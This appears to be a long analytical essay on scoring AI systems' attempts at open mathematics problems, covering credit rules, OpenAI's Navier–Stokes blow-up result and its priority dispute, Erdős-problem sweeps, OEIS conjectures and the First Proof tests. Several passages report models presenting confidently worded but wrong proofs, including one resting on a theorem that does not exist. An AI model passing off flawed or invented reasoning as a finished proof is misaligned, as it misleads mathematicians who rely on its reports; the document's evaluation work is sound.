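A system that exploits a mistake in the wording has solved the problem as written but not as intended. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which in 2000 offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven famous problems, has a sensible rule for such cases. Under its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a counterexample to most of the problems doesn't win the prize if the problem survives after being reworded or after a special case is removed, though the institute may give the author a small award from other funds. Benchmark developers could similarly acknowledge the correction, repair the statement and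 let every system try again. If that isn't practical, they should drop the problem from both the numerator and the denominator of the success rate.

Another awkward case is a proof that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, such as the Collatz conjecture, which is about what happens when we keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. If a new conjecture implies Collatz, anyone who proves the new conjecture also proves Collatz. Mathematicians would often treat a proof of that implication as the definitive result on the new conjecture, but Adamczewski and Bloom's rules give it no credit, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Partial credit seems about right, since the result is new and useful but the conjecture remains open.

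A system may also solve a problem by assuming a famous conjecture. That answer deserves partial credit until someone proves the conjecture, at which point the problem is solved. For example, any result that had assumed the Riemann hypothesis became unconditional in November 2026. An unchanged answer can therefore earn different credit at different dates.

Finally, somebody may find an old proof after the announcement, as happened with Erdős problem 333. The answer then drops from full to matched credit, whether the model repeated the old proof or found its own. That distinction still matters a great deal for judging what the model can do.

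### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result

The best-known dispute about full credit concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They apply Newton's second law to each small piece of fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with div u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (internal friction) and f any outside force, such as gravity. The left side is the fluid's acceleration. The condition div u = 0 means the fluid can't be compressed. The open question was whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed within a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up or a singularity.

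*Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (Fefferman, 2022), the Clay Institute's official version of the problem, requires a proof of any one of four statements about fluids in three dimensions.

| | In infinite space | In a space that repeats periodically |
|---|---|---|
| With no outside force, every smooth start has a smooth solution for all time | A | B |
| For some smooth start and some smooth outside force, no such solution exists | C | D |

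Statement A is about fluids with no outside force, while statement C allows one, so both could be true. A proof of C can therefore win the prize without settling A.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of C and D. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force sets off a vortex that spirals inwards, becoming narrower, longer and faster until its speed is infinite. The fluid's total energy stays finite. According to the abstract of OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, the construction works for every positive viscosity.

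The restrictions on the force make this hard. An infinite force could easily make a fluid move infinitely fast, so the official problem requires the force to be smooth and to die away at large distances and times. In OpenAI's solution, the terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity all grow without limit near the blow-up, but they cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force.

This Navier-Stokes result deserves full credit for the problem as the Clay Institute posed it. Fefferman said he was "thrilled that the problem was solved", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. But the result doesn't settle the better-known question of whether a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, as Awan (2026) points out in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*. Many experts saw the use of a force as a loophole, according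 to Faisal (2026) in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*.

The comparison with a misstated problem is tempting, but I think it fails on the facts of how the problem was written.

Fefferman explicitly included the force in statements C and D, and explained that the four options were meant to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem". That was a deliberate choice, unlike a careless author's failure to exclude the trivial group. The fairest score is therefore full credit for the Clay problem and none for statements A and B, which the result left open.

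Full credit is also separate from the prize. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules, a solution must appear in a suitable refereed publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the money.

On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a 79-page paper on blow-up with no outside force, along with about 600,000 lines of Lean. The Lean proof assumes that a particular numerical solution exists. Faisal reported that, a day after posting, they hadn't released the file containing that solution. Under a rule like Adamczewski and Bloom's, a proof with an extra assumption earns no credit until its authors supply the missing piece.

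### The priority dispute

Buckmaster and Alpöge were also central to a dispute over who deserved credit for the September result. They had been building on Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's method for producing blow-ups with a force. Tao (2026) explains that the method repeatedly adds small, rapidly varying corrections to an existing flow. The slower parts of the flow amplify each correction exponentially, so that it dominates the flow by the time the next one is added. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had produced singularities this way, but only with forces that weren't smooth.

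Scientific American reported that on 15 August Buckmaster and Alpöge, with help from language models, used the method to prove a blow-up with a smooth force for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and set a new internal model to work on all those still open. About 100 of its agents first solved a version of the Euler problem without a force. The company then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, and they had a proof on 5 September.

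Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's Codex, a coding assistant, for some of their work, and Buckmaster asked whether the new model had learned from that work. He said he didn't know and wasn't accusing anyone. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's unpublished work, though it couldn't at first rule out that anonymised usage data had helped improve its models. According to Awan, OpenAI later said that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months couldn't have influenced the system in any way.

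Buckmaster said that OpenAI had proposed leaving Alpöge's name off an announcement of the Navier–Stokes result. According to COIN360, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disputed this and wrote that he had never asked for Alpöge "to be removed from authorship of his own work". OpenAI recognises that the pair were first to obtain the result for the Euler equations with a force.

How the proof was produced doesn't affect whether it earns full credit, but it does affect what we can conclude from it about AI. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the result a milestone and says it follows a strategy closely related to one from Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. OpenAI's staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents and passed useful ideas between the groups. They also moved agents away from the other Millennium problems,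 so we can't treat this as one success in several equal attempts.

### Recording the AI's contribution and the strength of the check

A full solution can come from a model working alone or from a mathematician who used a model for one calculation, so the degree of AI contribution needs its own label. Three levels are enough for most purposes:

- **AI-discovered:** the model produced the central proof or object, and people checked it or wrote it up.
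- **AI co-developed:** people led the work, but the model supplied an essential step, such as a key lemma.
- **AI-assisted:** the model helped in a material way, for example by writing search software, but people supplied the main ideas.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof belongs in the top level, with a note about the human direction and the earlier strategy. Buckmaster and Alpöge's Euler result is harder to place, but "co-developed" seems the best fit. They started from a human research programme and guided the models for months, and Tao notes that the arguments contain significant AI input.

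The strength of the check also deserves a label, and the following order runs roughly from strongest to weakest:

1. Lean accepts the proof and independent people have compared the formal statement with the problem, or independent experts have endorsed the proof.
2. The maintainers of a problem catalogue have accepted the solution, or an outsider has rerun the test of a construction.
3. Lean accepts the proof, but nobody independent has examined the formal statement.
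4. Nobody independent has checked the answer.
5. Someone has seriously disputed the answer, or its authors have withdrawn it.

The top level contains two kinds of check because they catch different mistakes. Lean finds gaps that a referee might miss, while an expert may notice that the proof answers the wrong question or that the result has already been published. OpenAI produced both its Navier–Stokes proof and the Lean version, so the result was at level 3 when it was announced. Quanta Magazine noted that people still had to check that the Lean statement was equivalent to the intended one. Journal publication is best recorded separately, since it can come long after a reliable check.

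### One set of answers under three scoring rules

In this invented example, a system attempts 20 problems that the testers believe are open, and its answers are scored under three rules. The first rule gives credit only for new, full solutions to the intended problem. The second also accepts substantial progress, and the third accepts anything that equals or improves on the best known result.

| Outcome | Problems | New full solutions only | Solutions or substantial progress | Equals or improves |
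|---|---|---|---|---|
| New solution to the intended problem | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Much better bound, problem still open | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Same bound as the best known | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Solution that turns out to exist already | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Answer that exploits a mistake in the wording | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing useful | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Success rate** | **20** | **15%** | **35%** | **55%** |

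The rate more than triples across the columns, even though the system's work is the same in each. If the testers removed the problem that somebody had already solved and the one with the faulty wording, the strict rate would be 3 out of 18, or 17%.

Including partial credit in a single score doesn't solve the problem, because someone who saw only the percentage couldn't tell careful scoring with partial credit from careless scoring without it. If each better bound earned half a point, the system would have 5 points out of 20, or 25%. It would also score 25% if the testers gave no partial credit but failed to notice the old solution and the faulty wording.

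It is better to report the categories separately, so that readers can apply whichever rule suits their question. The 20 attempts comprised 3 full solutions, 4 partial results, 4 matched results, 1 answer to a misstated problem and 8 failures. The count of full solutions is the best main figure for comparing subfields, because a better bound is a natural kind of progress in combinatorics but may have no equivalent in a subfield whose problems mostly have yes-or-no answers.

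## Success rates on the Erdős problems

Three research teams have each given an AI system a fixed list of Erdős problems and reported how many it attempted and solved. The reported success rate rose only from 1.9% in December 2025 to 2.9% the following summer, but the problems became much harder. The first list contained every problem marked open on Bloom's website, including many that few people had ever tried, while the last contained only problems that Bloom considered important and difficult.

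| System | Date | Attempted | Limit per problem | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, a Gemini agent | 2–9 December 2025 | 700 problems | One answer | 13 (1.9%) |
| AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that writes Lean proofs | Published May 2026 | 353 Lean statements | 3,000 rounds of work | 9 (2.5%) |
| GPT-6 Astra, on the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark | Published September 2026 | 68 conjectures | $300 and 72 hours | 2 (2.9%) |

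### Gemini on 700 open problems

For the first sweep, Feng and colleagues used Aletheia, an agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini Deep Think model. Aletheia answered each problem in ordinary mathematical prose, and its built-in checker passed 212 of the answers. Specialists couldn't read that many, so mathematicians from other areas first cut them to 27, working quickly and accepting that they would misjudge some. Specialists then examined the 27 closely.

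Of the 200 answers with a definite verdict, 137 (68.5%) were fundamentally flawed and only 13 (6.5%) solved the problem that Erdős had intended. Another 12 answers were too ambiguous to mark as right or wrong, for example because the question was open-ended. Mathematicians did not review the 488 answers that Aletheia's checker rejected, so the sweep may have missed a few correct solutions.

The 13 successes earn very different amounts of credit. In this table, the last column adds each row to the ones above it.

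| Outcome | Erdős problems | Running share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| New solution to the whole problem | 652, 1051 | 0.3% |
| New solution to one part of the problem | 654, 1040 | 0.6% |
| Correct solution, but people later found an older one | 397, 659, 935, 1089 | 1.1% |
| Published solution that Aletheia located | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 | 1.9% |

The number of new solutions fell as people searched the literature. Jiang and colleagues cite a version of the count with five new solutions and eight existing ones, which gives a rate of 0.7%. The latest version has four new solutions and nine existing ones. Feng and colleagues say that every reduction came from searching the literature, never from a mathematical error. Google DeepMind (2026) accurately described the four as "autonomous solutions to four open questions", though two of those questions are parts of longer problems.

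Jiang and colleagues object to treating 13 out of 700 as a rate of successful proof, because the numerator mixes proofs with literature searches and the denominator relies on the website's labels. They are right, and the 1.9% is better understood as the share of listed problems whose status the sweep helped clarify. That share is useful to know but is a poor measure of proving ability.

Even the strictest figure depends on one disputed step in Aletheia's original answer to Problem 1051, which is about whether certain fast-converging series have irrational sums. The answer justified an important deduction with the words "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences imply". Four of the five mathematicians who graded it accepted this as standard, and the fifth thought it too loose. They couldn't agree, so the published paper uses the answer from a later run. If the fifth mathematician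 was right, the December sweep produced only one new solution to a whole problem, a rate of 0.1%.

The solutions were also modest. The team's experts thought that none of the four new ones would merit a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of student exercises. Problem 652 follows immediately from published results. Among the rediscoveries, problem 397 was a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team, and a 1981 paper had answered problem 1089 in a passing remark, apparently without its authors noticing. Problem 1051 is the main exception, because mathematicians working with Aletheia generalised its solution into a research paper.

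### AlphaProof Nexus on 353 Lean statements

The graders in the Gemini sweep spent much of their time on wrong proofs. In the next sweep, reported in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) avoided this by accepting only proofs that Lean had checked. They ran AlphaProof Nexus on every Erdős statement then in the Formal Conjectures library.

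The system starts from a Lean file that contains the conjecture and a placeholder for the proof. Several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro edit the file, and Lean reports an error whenever an edit breaks a rule. The copies can send an unproved step to AlphaProof, an older DeepMind system trained on olympiad-level problems, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure. A cheaper Gemini model ranks the unfinished drafts by how plausible, clear and novel they are, and later attempts build mostly on the highest-ranked ones. The search ends when no placeholders remain or after 3,000 rounds.

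Nine of the 353 searches succeeded. Problem 125, open since 1996, illustrates the mathematics involved. Let A be the set of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B the set of numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. Below a large number N, A has about N^0.63 members and B has about N^0.5. There are therefore more pairs (a, b), with a from A and b from B, than numbers below N, so the sums a + b might well fill some fixed share of all whole numbers.

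AlphaProof Nexus proved that, for suitable N, the share of numbers below N that are sums of a member of A and a member of B can be made as close to zero as desired. The largest member of A below 3ᵐ is about half of 3ᵐ, and the largest member of B below 4ᵏ is about a third of 4ᵏ. So when a power of 3 and a power of 4 are both close to N, there are no sums between about 5N/6 and N. The proof uses such near-coincidences repeatedly to thin out the sums.

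The first Lean version of this problem used the wrong notion of density. The system resolved that version, the team corrected it, and the system then resolved the corrected one too.

Nine of 353 is a success rate of 2.5% per statement. The nine statements came from seven problems, and by Adamczewski and Bloom's count, the system unambiguously resolved only four of those problems. Four of 353 is 1.1%, which is slightly too low as a rate per problem because some problems supplied several of the 353 statements. The list also wasn't a random sample of Erdős problems, since contributors to the library chose which ones to formalise.

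Tsoukalas and colleagues estimate the cost at a few hundred dollars per solved problem. They acknowledge that this excludes the cost of finding out which problems were solvable. If each of the 344 failures cost even $300, the whole sweep cost over $100,000, or about $12,000 per statement resolved. Failures probably cost more than successes because they run to the limit.

The elaborate design may not have been necessary. The team later gave the nine solved statements to a basic agent, in which copies of Gemini worked separately with only Lean's feedback. With 100 attempts at each statement, it solved all nine. The full system was two to five times cheaper on problems 125 and 138, but cost about twice as much on the rest. These results don't show how often the basic agent would succeed on the full list, since the team tested it only on statements it already knew an AI could solve. The underlying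 model mattered more, since the basic agent solved none of the nine when it ran on smaller Gemini models.

In a random sample of the failures, the best drafts often put the whole difficulty of the problem into one unproved lemma, or relied on supposedly established theorems that don't exist. Some of those drafts might have passed for proofs if they had been written in ordinary prose, which is a good reason to check proofs in Lean.

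### The integer-sequence conjectures

AlphaProof Nexus did much better on less prominent problems. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) catalogs sequences such as the primes, and many of its entries include conjectures. Tsoukalas and colleagues started with 2,649 open conjectures from the OEIS. They used Gemini to pick 500 that were non-trivial, interesting and suitable for automated proof, but not famous, and to translate them into Lean. Eight could not be used for technical reasons. To catch bad translations, the team required the system to prove that each formal definition gave the correct first few terms of its sequence before it tried the conjecture.

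The system proved 44 of the 492 conjectures, or 9%. Three months later, *OEIS Open* tested newer models on the same list, and on a random subset of 100 with a higher spending limit.

| Model | 492 conjectures, $50 limit | Subset of 100, $200 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 43% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 44% |

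This is some of the best evidence of how quickly success rates change, because the problems stayed the same. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 came out only about two and three months, respectively, after the Gemini model in AlphaProof Nexus. They also worked with much simpler software, at a similar average cost per success of roughly $10 or less. But some of Claude Opus 4.8's 147 successes may be on misstated conjectures, because *OEIS Open* used the translations without checking them further. By contrast, a person reviewed all 44 of AlphaProof Nexus's conjectures and found no translation errors.

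The share of problems resolved rose by only around ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, and it had not clearly levelled off at $200.

These results are weak evidence of how well AI systems would do on problems that mathematicians have worked on for decades. For 47% of the conjectures, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence has no links or references. One prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the conjectures. A high success rate on them mostly shows that a model can answer short, neglected questions about whole numbers, which is useful to anyone who has such a question.

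### FrontierMath Erdős

Adamczewski and Bloom gave each model one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős. Only the pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved any, succeeding on problems 74 and 126. Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resolved none, although Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of the integer-sequence subset. Bloom had included a problem only if a person who solved it could expect to publish the solution in a high-level journal.

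Two successes give only a rough estimate of the success rate. The exact 95% confidence interval for 2 out of 68 is about 0.4% to 10%. For the models with no successes, the interval is 0% to about 5%. These intervals overlap, so the scores alone don't establish that GPT-6 Astra is better than the others.

The interval assumes that the 68 conjectures are a random sample from a larger pool of similar problems, but Bloom picked his favourites, and seven of them are about Sidon sets. The interval is still a fair reason not to conclude much from the difference between, say, 3% and 6%.

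Proofs that are short on paper can also be very long in Lean. An OpenAI model's written proof resolving Erdős's unit distance conjecture took 18 pages, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Most of the extra length came from one deep theorem that Mathlib didn't contain. A model that found a proof like this would have had little chance of formalising it for $300.

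The 3% is also one model's rate in the summer of 2026. Epoch AI posts scores for newer models on the benchmark's page, which is the best place to check for a current rate.

### Repeated attempts and costs

Adamczewski and Bloom's further attempts with GPT-6 Astra raised the total number of conjectures it has solved from two to five, including those from the benchmark run.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
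|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47, $84, $150, $183, $218, $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154, $194, $247, $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

GPT-6 Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in every attempt, each time for less than $300. Its successes on the other three problems all cost more. If Adamczewski and Bloom repeated the benchmark run with the same limit, GPT-6 Astra would probably score 2 out of 68 again. The interval is wide mainly because the score depends on which problems happened to be on the list, and much less because of luck in a single run.

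The repeats also strengthen the case that GPT-6 Astra is better than the other four models. Those four attempted problems 74 and 126 once each, and all eight attempts failed. That would be unlikely if they were about as good as GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded ten times out of ten.

Repeated attempts at the same problem sometimes produced different arguments. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought there were three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74 and three among the four proofs of problem 126. The two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same.

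GPT-6 Astra failed to solve most of the conjectures on the list despite repeated attempts. It completed 172 attempts on these 56 conjectures, so its average chance of success per attempt on them is probably below 2%. The chance may be far lower for the hardest ones.

These failures account for nearly all of the more than $220,000 spent. The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, an average of $326 each. Including the cost of failed attempts raises the average to more than $15,700 per success.

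| Test | Average cost of a successful attempt | Total spending divided by problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| *OEIS Open*, Claude Opus 4.8 | $10 | Up to about $127 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, benchmark run | $233 | About $10,000 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, all attempts | $326 | Over $44,000 |

The figure of $127 assumes that each failed attempt used its full $50. The second column is the relevant one for someone who wants an open problem solved but doesn't know in advance which ones AI can solve.

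The $10,000 figure assumes that every failed attempt stopped at $300, but the testers had the prices wrong, and attempts that reached the limit had actually spent $545 to $572. The run therefore cost about $36,000 to $38,000, or around $12,000 per solution if we include the $405 disproof of problem 1. The model's budget tool showed the wrong amounts throughout, and the model might have worked differently with the correct ones.

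### The five solutions

Problem 1 is probably the oldest open problem in the catalogue. Erdős posed it in 1931, when he was 18, and called it "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best construction before 2026 brought it down to about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as we like if n is large enough. Its construction uses a sequence of matrices whose determinants shrink towards zero.

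Problem 74 is about infinite graphs that are almost bipartite. A graph is bipartite if its points can be coloured with two colours so that linked points always have different colours. Suppose any n points of the graph, with the links between them, can be made bipartite by deleting at most f(n) links, where f grows without limit but very slowly. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a graph could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly f grew. GPT-6 Astra proved that three colours always suffice if f grows slowly enough.

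In problem 126, we take n different whole numbers, add every pair, and count the primes that divide at least one of the sums. For 1, 3 and 5, the sums are 4, 6 and 8, so the only primes are 2 and 3. Erdős and Paul Turán proved in the 1930s that the number of primes grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős later asked for a proof that it grows faster. GPT-6 Astra's best proof shows that it grows at least as fast as √n, far more than he asked for.

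Problem 548 is the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962. A tree is a connected graph with no loops, and the conjecture says that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every tree with k points, for any k up to n. The proof is surprisingly short:

1. List the points of the graph in some order, and pick a later point in the list that has a link to the first one. If the graph has m links, there are 2m(n − 1)! ways to do this.
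2. An argument by induction shows that this number is at most C + (k − 2)n!, where C counts the cases in which the points up to the chosen one contain a copy of the tree that starts from the first point.
3. If the graph contains no copy of the tree, then C = 0, and so 2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!.
4. Dividing both sides by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A graph with more links than that must therefore contain the tree.

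Problem 571 concerns the maximum number of links a graph on n points can have without containing a given bipartite graph. If the given graph is a loop of four points, for example, the maximum grows like n^(3/2). Erdős and Miklós Simonovits asked whether every fraction from 1 up to, but not including, 2 is the exponent for some bipartite graph. GPT-6 Astra proved that it is. Bloom considers this the most difficult of the five solutions and expects mathematicians to need some time to work out how it relates to earlier research.

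All five proofs passed the Lean check, so their correctness isn't in doubt. Their originality is harder to judge, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famous problem may be solved by a small, overlooked change to a known method.

By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 conjectures (25%) had solutions from any source, according to Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page. Many came from the large collection of results that OpenAI published on 6 October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The 25% isn't comparable with the 3% because it combines the work of different systems, and possibly of people, with no common budget or limit on attempts. It does show that many of the conjectures GPT-6 Astra failed to solve at $300 had been solved two months later.

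### The history of the Erdős database

Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era*, which tracks daily changes to the database, reports that 35.5% of all problems in the catalogue had a solution in September 2025 and 47.2% had one by 17 October 2026. The number of unresolved problems still rose slightly, from 640 to 645, because Bloom and his contributors kept adding problems. We can reconstruct the change from Willems's monthly totals.

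| | Resolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 352 | 640 |
| Existing problems marked as resolved | +177 | −177 |
| New problems added | +54 | +176 |
| Resolved problems reopened | −6 | +6 |
| Problems removed | −1 | 0 |
| 17 October 2026 | 576 | 645 |

Almost a quarter of the growth in resolved problems came from the 54 that were already solved when they were added to the catalogue. These raised the resolved share even though nobody solved them during the period, while the newly added open problems lowered it. If contributors had added no problems, the same work on the original list would have raised the share much more.

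The 177 status changes can't give an AI success rate, because the database doesn't record how many problems people tried to solve with AI. The dates also don't show which model, if any, helped with a solution. Some changes correct the record without any new mathematics. In October 2025, for example, GPT-5 found old solutions to ten problems on the list, and that month has 28 changes, the joint highest monthly total.

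The dates are also those of database updates, which can come long after a problem is solved. Willems's snapshot of 17 October lists five problems as unresolved although the database already had Lean solutions to them, since a person may still need to review a solution before the status changes. Only one problem changed to resolved between 9 September and 17 October, a period that includes OpenAI's release. The 47.2% figure therefore leaves out most of the autumn's results.

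Tao's wiki is a better guide to what AI contributed. In July 2026, Jiang and colleagues counted about 60 contributions on it that involved no significant human help and for which nobody had found comparable earlier work. For about 25 more, comparable work turned up afterwards, and nearly 40 built on known papers. The largest group, well over 100, were collaborations in which people played a significant part. The contributions outnumber the problems newly marked as resolved, so they can't all be full solutions to separate open problems. The wiki also leaves out most failed attempts, so a success rate can't be calculated from it either.

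## Success rates on problems taken from current research

The Erdős problems reflect the interests of one mathematician, and most of them are about combinatorics or number theory. Other tests use questions that mathematicians in many subfields have met in their own work or in recent papers. The best scores on these tests range from 14% to 90%, largely because the problems differ so much. The highest scores are on problems that somebody had already solved privately, and the lowest is on a list that includes some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics.

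| Test | Date | Problems | Already solved in private? | Who judged the answers | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, first batch | February 2026 | 10 | Yes | Mathematicians, informally | 6, one of them disputed |
| First Proof, second batch | June 2026 | 10 | Yes | Referees | 6 |
| First Proof, third batch | October 2026 | 10 | Yes | Referees | 9 |
| Researchers' questions to ProofCouncil | Before June 2026 | 30 | No | The researchers who asked | 5 of 21 reviewed |
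| OpenProblemBench | October 2026 | 82 | No | Four AI models | 14% on average |
| Conjectures from recent papers | October 2026 | 200 | No | AI models | At most 105 |

### The first batch of First Proof

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten lemmas (minor theorems that help prove larger ones) from papers they had written but not yet released. Each had a proof of at most five pages and was the kind of problem one might give to a talented graduate student, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. Anyone had a week to try them. The rules barred mathematical help from people, but nobody enforced them.

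The organisers had already tried the problems on the best public models, which produced confidently worded proofs of all ten. Only two were correct, and a nearly identical proof of one of those already existed. During the week, amateurs and professional mathematicians built networks of models that checked each other's work, but these solved only one more problem, as Howlett (2026) reported a month later in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

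The companies did better with their internal systems. After experts checked the answers, five proofs from OpenAI and six from Google's Aletheia appeared to be correct, although the experts disagreed about one of Aletheia's six. Each company solved several problems that the other missed, and together they at least partly solved as many as eight. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Howlett that the models had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

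OpenAI's 5 out of 10 came from a model that was still in training that week, according to *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026), so it isn't a success rate for a fixed system. The model solved two problems at first and at least three more as its training went on. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts. They first thought that a sixth proof, of problem 2, was probably correct, but changed their minds after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Google said that nobody had intervened in Aletheia's work, but the organisers couldn't verify this.

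### The second batch

For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran every system themselves and recruited the 30 referees. Nature called this batch the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. The organisers tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses (programs that call a model many times and organise its work). ProofCouncil came mainly from ETH Zurich, the Moonshot Harness from UCLA, and Momus from Princeton. Each system had 24 hours, with no limit on spending and no human help.

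The organisers also screened the problems. Contributors gave candidates to several public models, with a 30-minute limit, and no model solved any of the final ten. The organisers dropped two other candidates because their answers followed quickly from published results. The ten are therefore probably harder for AI than a typical lemma from a research paper.

In this table, "flawless" and "minor" (minor revisions) are passes, while "major" (major revisions) and "reject" are failures.

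| Problem | Subfield | ProofCouncil | UCLA | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computability theory | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 2 | Discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 3 | Discrete probability | Minor | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 4 | Metric geometry | Reject | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 5 | Stochastic PDE | Flawless | Reject | Reject | Reject |
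| 6 | Lattice theory | No answer | Flawless | Flawless | Reject |
| 7 | Combinatorial topology | Flawless | Minor | Flawless | Minor |
| 8 | Matroids and tropical geometry | Reject | Major | Reject | Reject |
| 9 | Algebraic combinatorics | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject |
| 10 | Von Neumann algebras | Major | Reject | Major | Reject |
| **Passes** | | **6** | **5** | **5** | **1** |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, and 17 of the 39 solutions (44%) passed. Technical faults lowered the scores of two systems, ProofCouncil and Momus. Errors at OpenAI's end stopped ProofCouncil from answering problem 6. It would probably have solved the problem, because its main model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, did. Momus's developers found signs that at least four of the system's calls to its model had gone wrong.

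UCLA's harness also ran on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's underlying model. It passed the same five problems as that model did alone, but cost $4,799 instead of $117. ProofCouncil cost $3,186 and passed two problems that the single model missed, so extra computing power sometimes helps.

Larry Guth's problem 4, in metric geometry, was to prove a limit on which four-dimensional boxes can be connected by a map that never increases the area of a surface. No system made substantial progress, though ProofCouncil got somewhat further than the published literature. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a proof, but it relied on an earlier theorem of Guth's that doesn't exist. Guth had needed about two weeks to solve the problem, spending a third of his time on it.

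Problem 5 is about a stochastic equation for a quantity that spreads like heat along a rod while random noise disturbs it everywhere. The quantity also gets an infinitely sharp push wherever its value is zero. The question was whether this process can have more than one long-run statistical equilibrium. The contributors took four to five weeks to prove that it can't. They thought the push was too irregular for the classical methods, including one that uses Girsanov's theorem to compare random processes with and without a push.

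ProofCouncil found a way to use that theorem after all:

1. It bounded the total effect of the push with a recent tool called the stochastic sewing lemma.
2. The bound showed that the push is a small enough disturbance for Girsanov's theorem to apply.
3. It followed that any outcome with zero probability in the process without the push also has zero probability in the process with it.
4. A standard argument then rules out a second equilibrium.

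The contributors also used the sewing lemma in their proof, but differently, and step 3 of the solution is somewhat stronger than their corresponding step. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless.

Problem 3 turned out to be partly open. It concerns a set of coins whose weights add up to 1, each of which lands heads with probability p. The task is to find the values of p for which the coins landing heads have a total weight of at least p with probability at least p, however the weight is divided among the coins. This fails for p = 0.4, because with three equal coins at least two must land heads to reach a weight of 0.4, and the chance of that is 0.352.

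ProofCouncil proved that the statement fails for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2, and that it holds for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, along with another family of values that seems to be new. The contributors had already proved that it holds for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. Neither result settles all values up to 1/3, and the contributors suspect that doing so may be as hard as proving a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. The referees reasonably passed ProofCouncil's answer, but it only partly answers the question as posed. If only full solutions count, ProofCouncil solved 5 of the 10 problems, and the four systems together solved 6.

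The time people had spent on a problem poorly predicted whether AI could solve it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy put four to five months of work into problem 6, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it for $11. No system passed problem 8, which its contributors thought suitable for an advanced graduate student, or problem 10, which its contributors expected to take a strong graduate student two or three weeks.

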